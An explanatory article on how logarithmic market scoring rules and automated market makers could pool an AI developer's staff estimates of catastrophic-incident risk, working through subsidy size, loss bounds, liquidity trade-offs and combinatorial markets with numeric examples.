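# Market scoring rules for pooling AI lab staff's estimates of catastrophic incidents: what the subsidy does to the number

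## Why would an AI developer want a market in its staff's risk estimates?

A market scoring rule combines many people's probability estimates into one. A sponsor posts an opening probability for an event, and anyone who disagrees may change it. Once the outcome is clear, the sponsor pays or charges each person according to how much their change improved or worsened the forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the rule in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) as a cross between two older methods, paying individuals for accurate forecasts and letting people bet against one another. An AI developer could sponsor such a market among its employees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic AI incident.

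A market appeals to an AI developer because evidence about risk is spread across its staff. The engineer who runs a model's containment tests has seen things that the head of product has not, and the security team has seen other things. People with the same evidence also disagree about what it means. A board deciding whether to release a model would like one number, as would an outside assessor, but asking staff individually produces a different number from each person.

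### Estimates that staff already hold

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that "neither company is acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two serving Anthropic employees backed parts of the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed in a post that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (reproduced in TechSpot, 2026).

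That is a personal estimate of the probability that AI kills every human being by about 2036. It is a lower bound with no upper bound, and it leaves out smaller disasters. It concerns superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves, not the models now in use, whose risk Hubinger called low. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% would be roughly 1% a year, but nothing in Hubinger's reasoning justifies an even spread, so a manager can't get a number for the next 12 months from the post.

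Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team and was also writing in a personal capacity, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If Marks is right, the answer a board gets will depend on whom it asks. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave 5% to human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question specified loss of control over AI. The survey covers a broader range of outcomes than Hubinger's estimate, so the similar numbers only weakly support each other.

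In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), objects to picturing AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers do. People can accept this and still give probabilities, but any employee's estimate then contains a guess about how the employer will behave, including how it will react to the estimate.

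Forecasts by staff can also settle formal safety questions. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the baseline pace, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended prospectus for its share offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the passage, which bases the decision on the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The threshold measures the speed of research, not the risk of catastrophe, but Anthropic still relied on its own expectations to make a consequential safety judgment. Zinner points out that it did not name the future models or say how much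 acceleration it expected from them, or when.

Well-informed people had disagreed about the same threshold only days before. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to private data, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had seen only the public version of its findings, judged in early November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Outsiders could not easily settle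 the disagreement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative.

Developers publish much of this judgment in words rather than numbers. In the headings of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rates it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment (goals at odds with their developer's) that nobody has noticed. The report lists four narrower claims under that one, each rated "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If the ratings were numbers, a reader could check whether the four combine to give the first. Anthropic has also surveyed its staff, but METR (2026), in an earlier review, thought the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

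### What developers have tried

At least two AI developers, Google and Anthropic, have internal markets where employees bet play money on such things as when a team will finish a project, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, a newsletter article that cites the news site The Information. Any Google employee can write a question for the company's market, Gleangen, and most of its content is secret, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwartz, 2024) describes how hard it was to turn forecasts from an earlier Google market into decisions.

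There is no public record of an AI developer running a market on a safety question, though Google is secretive enough that one could exist. For now, the case for or against such a market has to rest on theory and on other companies' experience with markets on other subjects.

Employees' knowledge seems to be worth money to bettors. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts on the public betting site Polymarket together made over $13,000 when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days before a deadline they had bet on. Nobody has shown that the winners were insiders, and The Deep View doubted that anyone at OpenAI would risk a job for a few thousand dollars. But Drew notes in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are hurrying to stop employees from betting on confidential information, which closes off public markets as a way to learn what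 staff know. An internal market would let staff bet on what they know while keeping the information inside the company.

### Probabilities, odds and honest reports

If a well-calibrated person gives many events a 5% probability, about one in twenty of them will happen. Money makes such an estimate testable. For example, an AI developer could issue a contract that pays $1 if a defined incident happens within 12 months and nothing otherwise. The contract is worth 5 cents to someone who believes the probability is 5% and cares only about average winnings. If the price is 1 cent, this person can buy it for an expected profit of 4 cents, and their buying will tend to push the price up. That is why people read the price as a probability.

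Log odds measure changes in small probabilities better than percentage points do. The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so 1% is −4.60, 5% is −2.94 and 50% is 0. Going from 1% to 5% is a move of 1.65, while going from 50% to 54%, also four points, is a move of only 0.16. Log odds also let evidence be combined by addition. Suppose a failed containment test is five times as likely in a year that ends in an incident as in one that does not. Learning of the failure multiplies anyone's odds of an incident by five, which adds 1.61 to their log odds whatever their starting estimate.

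A developer that asks one employee for a probability and pays for accuracy can use a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which someone who wants to maximise their expected payment does best by reporting their true probability. A payment proportional to the probability the employee gave to what actually happened does not have this property. Someone who believes an incident has a 5% chance would earn most on average by reporting zero, because lowering the report increases the payment if no incident occurs, which they consider 95% likely.

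The logarithmic rule is one such formula. If the employee reports r, the sponsor pays a + b ln(r) when the incident happens and a + b ln(1−r) when it does not. Here a is a flat fee that has no effect on which report is best, and b is a dollar amount that scales the payments. With a at $2,000 and b at $10,000, an employee who believes 5% faces these prospects:

| Report | Payment if no incident | Payment if incident | Expected payment |
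|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,899 | −$44,052 | −$398 |
| 5% | $1,487 | −$27,957 | $15 |
| 10% | $946 | −$21,026 | −$152 |

An employee who believes the risk is 5% but reports 1% receives $412 more in a year without an incident and $16,094 less in a year with one. At odds of 1 to 19, the employee loses $413 on average. Honest reporting maximizes the expected payment for any belief p. The expected payment from reporting r is a + b[p ln(r) + (1−p) ln(1−r)], and its slope with respect to r, b[p/r − (1−p)/(1−r)], is zero only at r = p. The expected cost of a false report is b times p ln(p/r) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−r)), which statisticians call the relative entropy between belief and report. For a belief of 5% and a report of 1%, the relative entropy is 0.0413, and multiplying it by b gives the $413.

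All of this assumes a person who is neutral about risk and values a dollar equally whether or not the event happens, as Hanson (2007) specifies in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. An employee who could lose $27,957 will probably not be risk-neutral about it. In the 2003 paper, Hanson grants that such complications can distort reports in theory, but adds that practitioners do not usually consider them big problems. That reassurance comes from fields such as weather forecasting, where forecasters' livelihoods rarely depend on the weather.

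### Two older ways to get one number

If the developer paid each employee by a scoring rule and averaged their estimates, the average could be wrong because it would not account for whether the employees had the same evidence. Suppose two employees both start at 1%, and each then learns something that multiplies the odds by five. Each reports 4.8%, so the average is also 4.8%. That is right if both learned of the same failed test. If they learned of two unrelated failures, the evidence multiplies the odds by 25 and the answer should be 20%. The two reports are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can tell which answer is right.

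The average also depends on whether employees update on new evidence before or after their estimates are combined. If one employee says 1% and another 9%, the average is 5%, and evidence that multiplies the odds by ten raises it to 34%. If each employee updates first, the average is 29%. Hanson (2003) cites a general result that makes more sophisticated formulas look unpromising. Ideally, a pooling formula would give the same answer whether it is applied before or after new evidence arrives, or before or after a variable is dropped, and would keep two events independent if every contributor thinks they are. Any formula that meets at least two of these three conditions just copies one contributor. Hanson observes that the usual practice is to give up on pooling and appoint one expert per question, which in an AI company would mean relying on the containment lead's estimate for containment.

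Betting avoids this problem because people respond to one another's offers, so the price can reflect evidence that nobody states aloud. But every bet needs someone to take the other side. Suppose one engineer knows something about the incident, and the other staff know that they have no information of their own. If the engineer offers to buy the contract for 3 cents, a sensible colleague will suspect that the engineer may know something, and decline. Hanson calls this the thin-market problem, and a company with a dozen people close to the relevant evidence has a thin market on most safety questions. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) lists thinness among the handicaps of company markets, along with weak incentives and traders with ulterior motives.

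Adding more traders does not fully solve this problem. When people bet only for money, one side's gain is the other's loss. Willingness to bet therefore suggests that a person knows something, and fully rational traders would not trade with each other. Real markets depend on people who trade anyway, and Hanson doubted that a sponsor could attract many more of them to a new market.

### One rule, shared in sequence

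Hanson's answer was to let people take turns with a single scoring rule. Whoever changes the posted probability receives the score of the new report and pays the score of the one it replaces. An engineer can trade alone because the sponsor takes the other side. When many people take part, each sees the current probability and decides whether to move it, as in a betting market. Hanson (2003) expected the shared rule to match ordinary scoring rules when there are few traders and betting markets when there are many, though his chart of this benefit is based on reasoning rather than data.

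The invented developer can now open its market at a price of 1%, with the scale b, now called the subsidy parameter, set to $10,000. The contract still pays $1 if the defined incident happens within 12 months. The incident must be something short of extinction, because otherwise nobody would be alive to collect. An employee who believes the probability is 5% expects to make $413 by moving the price there, the same amount that falsely reporting 1% cost in the single-person case. The pooled number is the market's probability when the board checks it.

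How far the board should trust that number depends partly on b. At $1,000, the same correction is worth $41 on average, which may be too little to justify an afternoon spent reading test logs. At $100,000, it is worth $4,129, but the employee must be ready to lose $4,124 if the year passes without an incident, and may stop trading well before the price reaches 5%. Hanson (2007) explains that people stop moving the price when they no longer want the extra risk. The same staff with the same beliefs could therefore leave different numbers under different subsidies. How far to trust the number also depends on whether the staff trade on what they believe. They all work for the sponsor, they could lose their jobs and savings in an incident whatever they had bet, and a high number might delay the product that funds their salaries.

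## How does a market scoring rule turn trades into a probability?

Suppose three employees trade in the invented developer's market during the year. A containment engineer raises the price from 1% to 3%, a security analyst raises it to 5%, and a product manager brings it down to 2%, where it stays. Each receives the logarithmic score of the new figure and pays the score of the old one. A move from r to s therefore pays b ln(s/r) if the incident happens and b ln((1−s)/(1−r)) if it does not. With b at $10,000, and rounding to the nearest dollar:

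| Trader | Move | If the incident happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1% to 3% | +$10,986 | −$204 |
| Analyst | 3% to 5% | +$5,108 | −$208 |
| Manager | 5% to 2% | −$9,163 | +$311 |
| All three | 1% to 2% | +$6,931 | −$102 |

The bottom row also shows what one person would have received for moving the price straight from 1% to 2%. The scores in between cancel, because the analyst pays the engineer's score and the manager pays the analyst's. However many trades people make, the sponsor pays only the difference between the first report's score and the last's, so it can work out its maximum loss before the market opens.

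Because a payment can be negative, Hanson requires traders to show that they can cover their largest possible loss, for example by depositing the money. The engineer deposits $204. The manager, who thinks the price is too high, has to deposit $9,163 for the chance to make $311. When the event is rare, lowering the price ties up far more money than raising it.

### Why a single trade goes to the trader's own belief

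The score of the sponsor's 1% is subtracted whatever the engineer reports, so the engineer can only maximize the score of the new report. The logarithmic rule is proper, so a risk-neutral engineer who trades once does best by posting their true belief. Hanson compares this trader to someone who has filled in a report incorrectly and wants to fix it before it becomes official.

An engineer who believes the probability is 3% has these options:

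| New price | Loss if no incident | Gain if incident | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $102 | $6,931 | $109 |
| 3% | $204 | $10,986 | $132 |
| 4% | $308 | $13,863 | $117 |
| 5% | $412 | $16,094 | $83 |
| 10% | $953 | $23,026 | −$234 |

The engineer's expected profit peaks at 3%, as it should, but stopping at 2% reduces it by only $22. The rule pays much more for the first half of a correction than for the second, so an employee who feels awkward about posting 3% loses little money by holding back.

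The $132 is b times the relative entropy between the engineer's belief and the old price, the same quantity that gave the cost of a false report. Here the relative entropy is 0.03 × ln(3) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99), or 0.0330 − 0.0198 = 0.0132. It measures how much better the engineer expects to score with their own probability than with the posted one, so it is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Swapping the belief and the price changes the result. Someone who believes 1% and finds the price at 3% expects to make $92 by correcting it.

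The same measure gives the expected profit from stopping at any other price. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) writes a trader's expected profit as the relative entropy between belief and old price, minus the relative entropy between belief and new price. For the engineer who stops at 2%, the difference is 0.0132 − 0.0022, or about 0.0109 when calculated from unrounded values. Multiplying by b gives the $109 in the table.

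Relative entropy also shows why the logarithmic rule suits small probabilities. Correcting a price from 1% to 3% is worth $132, while correcting one from 50% to 52% is worth $8. The main alternative, the quadratic rule, scores a forecast by squared errors. By the formula in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026), a quadratic market with the same b would pay $8 for either correction, which is too little to persuade most engineers to reread test logs.

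Hanson preferred the logarithmic version for a different reason. It lets employees bet on an incident conditional on the model's release without changing the market's probability of release. No other market scoring rule has this property when there are three or more possible outcomes.

*Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) lists the conditions under which a trade reveals a belief. The trader must be risk-neutral, have enough money, and not revise their belief on seeing the price. Beyond these conditions, the trader must also ignore later trades, since someone who plans to trade again may gain by misleading colleagues first. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents trade under the logarithmic rule, therefore calls the price at which a trader stops the "myopically optimal price".

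### The same rule as a shop that sells shares

Employees would probably see a price and a button for buying shares, rather than a form for entering a probability. They would trade with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) called the logarithmic version the de facto standard for prediction markets and named Microsoft and Yahoo! among its users.

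According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), large public markets with substantial trading volume now run on order books, where traders post offers to one another. Polymarket, for example, started with an automated market maker and later switched. According to the same paper, a subsidized market maker is worth its cost when traders are scarce, as they are in a company's market on a safety question.

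The market maker sells two kinds of share. One pays $1 if the incident happens and the other pays $1 if it does not. Let q₁ and q₂ be the numbers outstanding. A cost function keeps the running total of what traders have paid:

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of an incident share is the slope of C with respect to q₁, which equals e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)). The two prices always add up to $1, so they can serve as probabilities.

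Dividing one price by the other gives odds of e^((q₁−q₂)/b), so the log odds are (q₁−q₂)/b. Buying q incident shares therefore raises the log odds by q/b, whatever the starting price. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) expresses the same relation as the number of shares needed to move the price, which is b times the change in log odds.

This formula gives a price of 50% when no shares are outstanding. The sponsor starts the count with 45,951 no-incident shares that nobody owns, so that the market opens at 1%. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) gets the same effect by writing a constant into the cost function.

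To move the probability from 1% to 3%, the engineer raises the log odds from −4.595 to −3.476. The difference is 1.119, which multiplied by $10,000 gives 11,190 shares to buy. The first share costs about 1 cent and the last about 3 cents. C rises from $46,051.70, an accounting figure that nobody paid, to $46,255.79, so the engineer pays the difference of $204.09, an average of 1.8 cents a share. If the incident happens, the shares pay $11,190 and the engineer gains $10,986. If it does not, the engineer loses the $204. These are the payments in the first row of the opening table.

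The match is exact for every trade. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, derive the cost function by requiring the two forms to pay the same whatever happens. Taking the logarithm of the price formula shows why they do:

b ln(p₁) = q₁ − C(q)

The left side is the logarithmic score of the current price if the incident happens. The right side is what the outstanding incident shares would then pay, minus the running total. A trade changes the left side by the new score minus the old score, and the right side by the shares bought minus their cost. These changes must be equal, and the same holds for the other outcome.

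Chen and Vaughan (2010) proved in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* that the equivalence also holds for scoring rules other than the logarithmic one. Any strictly proper scoring rule with finite, smoothly varying scores has a matching share market, provided no price is zero. The logarithmic market always meets the condition on prices, because a trader who set the incident's price to zero would owe an infinite sum if the incident happened.

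### Why the order and size of trades do not matter

A trade costs the difference between two values of C, so only the starting and finishing points affect the total. If the engineer pauses at 2%, the first 7,033 shares cost $101.52 and the remaining 4,157 cost $102.57, which still adds up to $204.09. Overshooting to 10% and selling back down to 3% would have the same net cost. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) describes the cost as the price added up along any path between the two points. Nobody can profit by splitting an order, or by pushing the price up and then down again while no one else trades.

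The same arithmetic gives the sponsor's average loss. *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) shows that if the closing price is the right probability, this loss is b times the relative entropy of the closing price with respect to the opening price. For the three employees, who moved the price from 1% to 2%, it is $39.

If 2% is right, the $39 is the manager's average gain of $121 plus the engineer's of $20, minus the analyst's average loss of $102. Most of the manager's reward for bringing the price back from 5% comes from the analyst who pushed it there. The developer pays little for mistakes that a colleague later corrects, as long as the colleague can deposit $9,163.

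A trading fee would spoil some of this. *Who Aggregates Information?* analyses a fee on purchases of either kind of share, which makes a buyer stop when the price plus the fee reaches their belief. With a 2% fee, someone who believes 3% would buy incident shares only while the price was below 2.94%, and no-incident shares only while it was above 4.94%. Between those prices they would not trade. That gap of two percentage points is twice the opening price of the developer's contract, though it would hardly matter for an election.

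### How the price comes to hold more than one person's evidence

In the description so far, each trader replaces the previous trader's number with their own. Abernethy and colleagues point out that if risk-neutral traders never learn from the price, the market does no real pooling, and the closing price is the belief of whoever traded last. Pooling happens when a trader treats the price as evidence and combines it with what they already know.

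In the averaging example, two employees each learn something that multiplies the odds of an incident by five. The first buys 16,094 shares, which is b times ln(5), and the price goes from 1% to 4.8%. If the second knows of an unrelated failure, they should multiply the posted odds by five again by buying another 16,094 shares, which takes the price to 20%. If the second has only heard about the same failed test, they should leave the price at 4.8%. The market can therefore reach the right answer in both cases, which averaging could not.

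Evidence of a given strength always corresponds to the same number of shares, but the cost of those shares depends on the current price. The first employee pays $392 and the second pays $1,759 because the price has risen by then.

However, the second employee has to know which case they are in, and they can't tell from a price of 4.8%. It could reflect the failed test they know about, a different one, or a colleague's bad mood. In one of Abernethy and colleagues' models, every trader holds a private sample of the same size and weighs it against the price, which summarizes all the earlier samples. The closing price is then a plain average of the samples and the opening price. Traders need to know how many people have already traded to weigh their samples correctly, so the paper recommends that the market display the count.

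For a safety question, the count would help less than a note of what each trade was based on, because two engineers who read the same log have only one sample between them. Under the formula, buying 16,094 shares moves the price by the same amount whether the buyer ran the containment test or misread its results. Only another employee who knows which happened and is willing to trade on it can correct the price.

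## How does the most the sponsor can lose set the subsidy?

The developer's loss is the score of the final price minus the score of its opening price. If the incident happens, that comes to:

b ln(final price) − b ln(opening price) = b ln(final price / opening price)

Moshrefi and colleagues derive the same formula from the cost function by subtracting what traders paid from what their shares pay out. The formula holds for every outcome, using that outcome's prices. For the three employees, who doubled the price from 1% to 2%, it gives the developer's $6,931 loss if an incident occurs and its $102 gain if none does. A sponsor loses money when trading has raised the price of the outcome that occurs, which improves the forecast, and makes money when trading has lowered that price.

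No price can exceed 100%, so the developer's loss if an outcome occurs is at most b ln(1/opening price). The outcome with the lowest opening price therefore determines the most the developer can lose. With b at $10,000 and an opening price of 1%, the developer can lose up to $46,052 if the incident happens and about $100 if it does not. Adding a rarer outcome raises the maximum loss. If the developer split the contract by severity and opened the worst category at 0.01%, it could lose up to $92,103.

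When n outcomes open at equal prices, each price is 1/n and the sponsor can lose at most b ln n. Writers on these markets usually quote this formula, which gives b ln 2, or $6,931, for a yes-or-no question. A developer that used that figure for a market opening at 1% would set aside less than a sixth of what it could lose.

The developer could get the lower bound by opening at 50%, but it would then pay staff for telling it what it already knew. If they all agreed that the risk was 1%, they would move the price from 50% to 1% and collect $6,831 in a year without an incident. Hanson shows that a sponsor minimizes its expected payments by opening at its own best estimate.

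### What the sponsor should expect to pay

Suppose the opening price of 1% is right, and staff always find out what will happen before the market closes. The developer then has a 1% chance of paying $46,052 and a 99% chance of paying about $100, for an average of $560. This average is b times the entropy of the opening prices, a measure of uncertainty calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by the logarithm of 1 over that probability and adding the results.

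Staff will usually learn less than that, and the developer will then pay less. Hanson puts the expected payment at b times the drop in entropy between the opening and final prices. For example, suppose the containment test fails in 10% of years with an incident and 2% of years without one. An employee who trades on a failure expects to make $382, and one who trades on a pass expects to make 34 cents. The test fails only about one year in fifty, so if its result is all that anyone learns, the developer pays about $8 on average.

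If the developer's estimate of the risk is right, $560 is therefore also the most the staff can expect to earn in total. That is very little money for a year of vigilance. Employees who think the estimate is too low will expect more. If the right probability is 5%, staff with perfect foresight would earn $2,398 on average. Of this, $1,985 comes from the entropy of a 5% risk, and the other $413 is the reward for correcting the price.

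*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (Agrawal, Delage and colleagues, 2009) interprets such payments as what a sponsor is prepared to lose to learn that its prior belief was wrong. If the developer opens the market at 1% with b at $10,000, it offers an average of $1,445 to learn that the risk is 10%, and $16,145 to learn that it is 50%.

Some of the subsidy may go to employees who hear of an incident early rather than to those who forecast it. If an incident happens while the price is at 2% and trading is still open, the first employees to hear of it can buy shares until the price is close to 100%. They would collect up to $39,120, while those who had raised the price from 1% to 2% before the incident would get $6,931. To avoid this, the developer would have to suspend trading as soon as anyone suspected an incident.

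### Choosing b from a budget

A finance department is more likely to approve a maximum loss than a value of b. Dividing that maximum by ln(1/opening price) gives the largest b it allows. The table lists these values of b for a maximum loss of $50,000. The last column gives the average profit of an employee who learns something, such as the failed test, that multiplies the odds by five.

| Opening price | Largest b | Most the sponsor should expect to pay | Average profit from the evidence |
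|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $72,100 | $50,000 | $17,499 |
| 1% | $10,900 | $608 | $414 |
| 0.1% | $7,200 | $57 | $29 |

The same guarantee funds a thinner market when the sponsor thinks the event is rarer. From the top row to the bottom row, b falls by a factor of ten and the reward for the same evidence falls by a factor of 600. Most of the drop in the reward comes from the event's low probability rather than from b. Evidence that multiplies small odds by five still leaves a small probability, so the shares rarely pay out.

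The developer could instead start from the reward it wants to offer. To make the failed test worth $2,000 to whoever traded on it, the developer would need to set b at about $52,400. It would then have to be able to pay $241,000, though it would expect to pay at most about $2,900. The reserve may be harder to explain to a finance department than the expected cost.

The developer can shrink the reserve by capping the price. Under the logarithmic rule, moving the price from 1% to 10% uses up half of the loss bound, and moving it from 10% to 100% uses up the rest. If the developer refused to sell incident shares above 10%, it could double b for the same guarantee, but the price could then never show the board that the risk was higher than 10%.

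### Why a fixed guarantee cannot buy depth at every price

A market is deep, or liquid, at a given price if traders have to buy many shares to move it. Chen and Pennock connect depth to the loss bound through the sponsor's exposure on each share. A share sold for 30 cents, for example, exposes the sponsor to a loss of 70 cents. The loss bound is the sum of these exposures over every share the sponsor would sell as the price climbs to $1. In a deeper market, the sponsor sells more shares at each price, so the loss bound is larger. If two different designs have the same loss bound, each must therefore be deeper than the other at some price. Chen and Pennock prove this for smooth pricing rules that treat all outcomes alike.

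Agrawal and colleagues describe a rule under which the sponsor cannot lose money, but note that it would accept very few orders and extract little information. They also find that an earlier mechanism, based on logarithmic utility, puts no limit on the sponsor's loss.

Chen and Pennock also work out that the cheapest way to guarantee a minimum depth at every price is to raise the price linearly as shares are sold, as the quadratic rule does. If all n outcomes open at the same price, the most the sponsor can lose under this rule is b(n−1)/n, which is below b however many outcomes there are. For a yes-or-no question that opens at 50% with b at $10,000, that is $5,000, against $6,931 under the logarithmic rule. At 50%, it takes about 400 shares to move the price by one percentage point under either rule. The additional $1,931 pays for the logarithmic market's extra depth away from 50%, where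 depth is needed for a rare incident.

The most the sponsor can lose under the quadratic rule also depends on the opening price. If the market opens at 1%, the maximum loss is 1.96b, so a $50,000 limit allows b of about $25,500. An employee could then take the price to zero by spending $1,015 on no-incident shares, which no finite purchase can do under the logarithmic rule. The employee would make a $5 profit if no incident occurred that year.

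### Spreading the loss over prices

A sponsor who knows the most it can lose still doesn't know when, or at which prices, it will lose the money. Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026) address this in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* by treating the subsidy as a pool of shares. The developer's logarithmic market would open with a pool of 46,052 incident shares and about 100 no-incident shares, worth $560 at the opening prices. As evidence arrives, traders who know the new probability buy from the pool at the old price, and the pool loses value. In a uniform-loss design, the pool loses the same fraction of its value at every price for a given flow of information.

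Losing the same fraction of its value means the pool loses fewer dollars when the outcome is nearly certain, because the pool is worth less then. Moallemi and colleagues derive one version of the pool for events that depend on a running score, such as a match or an election count. That version is worth 15 times as much at 50% as at 1%, so it loses money 15 times as fast.

The right formula depends on how the sponsor expects the price to move. The score version suits a quantity that drifts up and down until the deadline. If evidence adds up in log odds, as it does with a series of failed tests, the constant-product rule gives uniform loss. This rule keeps the product of the two share counts in the pool fixed. The logarithmic rule gives uniform loss for a third pattern of price movements.

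All four designs in the table start at a probability of 1%, and the sponsor can lose at most $50,000 in each. The figures follow from the formulas in the two papers, with evidence that again multiplies the odds by five.

| Design | Shares to move the price from 1% to 2% | Shares to move it from 50% to 51% | Most the sponsor should expect to pay | Average profit from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
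| Quadratic | 1,020 | 1,020 | $505 | $74 |
| Uniform-loss, score version | 5,850 | 538 | $572 | $328 |
| Logarithmic | 7,636 | 434 | $608 | $414 |
| Uniform-loss, constant-product version | 15,037 | 201 | $1,000 | $735 |

The constant-product rule does best near 1%, where it pays the employee who found the failed test nearly twice as much as the logarithmic rule would. Above about 5.7%, however, it provides less liquidity than the logarithmic rule, so a price high enough to alarm the board would be easier for one person to raise or lower.

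*Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (Shabashev, 2025) reports that the play-money site Manifold adjusts the constant-product rule for markets that open away from 50%. The ordinary rule would leave most of the developer's no-incident shares outside the pool, but Manifold's formula puts them in. For a market that opens at 1%, this roughly doubles the depth again, but it puts the sponsor's whole stake at risk even if no incident happens. In that case, traders could take most of the stake only by pushing the price extremely close to zero.

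For this developer, the case for uniform losses is weaker than the case for depth at low prices. Moallemi and colleagues argue that uniformity stops outside investors from withdrawing their money whenever the price reaches a costly level, but an AI developer would be the only investor in its own market. They also acknowledge that a sponsor may care more about some prices than others. A board with a rule against releasing a model above 5%, for example, might want most of the subsidy near that price. They assume that prices move continuously, but an incident without warning would make the price jump from about 1% to 100%.

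They show that a sponsor can also control when it loses the money by adding to the pool or withdrawing from it during the year. In one example, a sponsor using the score version wants its expected losses to build up steadily. Information arrives faster near the deadline, so the sponsor has to withdraw money as the deadline approaches. After nine months of a 12-month contract, the market is half as deep as at the start. This schedule would suit a budget holder better than a board that reads the price in the last quarter.

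### Letting the market deepen as people trade

In *A Practical Liquidity-Sensitive Automated Market Maker*, Othman, Sandholm and colleagues make b a constant fraction of all the shares outstanding instead of fixing it in advance, which they call "more art than science". Early trades move the price a lot and later ones move it less. The sponsor can make its maximum loss as small as it likes by starting with few shares.

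The drawback is that the prices no longer add up to $1. Othman and colleagues prove that no pricing rule can keep its prices summing to $1, charge the same for a trade however the trader splits it, and become deeper with volume. They give up the first. With the fraction set at 5%, the two prices add up to as much as $1.07 when the outcomes are equally likely.

Near 1% the excess is smaller in cents but matters more. An incident share would cost 1.28 cents and a no-incident share 99.28 cents, so anyone who put the risk between 0.72% and 1.28% would have no reason to trade. The board would get a range 0.56 percentage points wide, which is more than half the estimate. The excess can earn the sponsor a profit, but that profit is guaranteed only if the market closes while the outcome is still fairly uncertain, and a market on a rare incident will usually close with the incident price near zero.

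A company market would not gain much extra depth either. If b started at $10,000, buying 11,190 shares, as the engineer did, would raise it by less than 6%. Starting b at $1,000 would cut the developer's maximum loss to $4,605, provided that nobody owns the starting shares, but the first employee to act on the failed test would expect to make less than $38. The blog Bayesian Investor objected in 2010 that the newer design gives early traders little reason to do research, whereas Hanson's subsidizes it. The blog recommended the newer design for questions that people would trade on anyway, but a dozen engineers with other work to do may not trade without a subsidy.

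Later work has not removed the conflict. In *A General Volume-Parameterized Market Making Framework*, Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues prove that a market maker that sets prices from the history of trades cannot have all five of these desirable properties: a bounded loss, no risk-free profits for traders, depth that grows with volume, a shrinking gap between buying and selling prices, and prices that always reflect the information in a trade.

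### Asking several linked questions at once

A developer will probably want to ask about more than one event, such as whether it will release a model this year, whether someone will steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and whether the incident will happen. The answers are connected, and an employee may know more about a connection than about either event. A security analyst could be sure that a theft would make an incident much more likely, but have no idea how likely a theft is.

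Hanson shows that one market using the logarithmic rule can cover every combination of answers to several questions without raising the maximum expected cost above that of separate markets with the same b, because the entropy of the combinations is never greater than the sum of the entropies of the separate questions. With b at $10,000, separate markets on ten yes-or-no questions that each open at 1% have a total maximum expected cost of $5,600. A single market on all 1,024 combinations of answers has a maximum expected cost no higher than that, and staff can use it to bet on any link between the questions.

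This result applies to the expected cost, but the loss bound can behave differently. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that it will release the model, and puts the risk of an incident at 1.9% if it does and 0.1% if it does not, for an overall risk of 1%. Two separate markets would have a maximum expected cost of $7,491 and a loss bound of $52,983. A single market whose opening prices reflect the link between release and incident would have a slightly lower maximum expected cost, $7,442. But its loss bound would be $76,009, because its rarest combination, an incident without a release, opens at 0.05%. The developer would save about $50 on average but have to reserve another $23,026. If it opened the combined market as though the two events were unrelated, and left staff to supply the link, the loss bound would stay at $52,983.

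Running a separate market for each combination would be worse, because the sponsor would pay for the same information many times. Moshrefi and colleagues tested this on bets that combine several results from one basketball game. When they replayed trades from 83 games on the betting exchange Kalshi, separate logarithmic markets lost $174,050 in total. Their design, which passes information from the simple bets to the combinations that contain them, made $31 with the same b.

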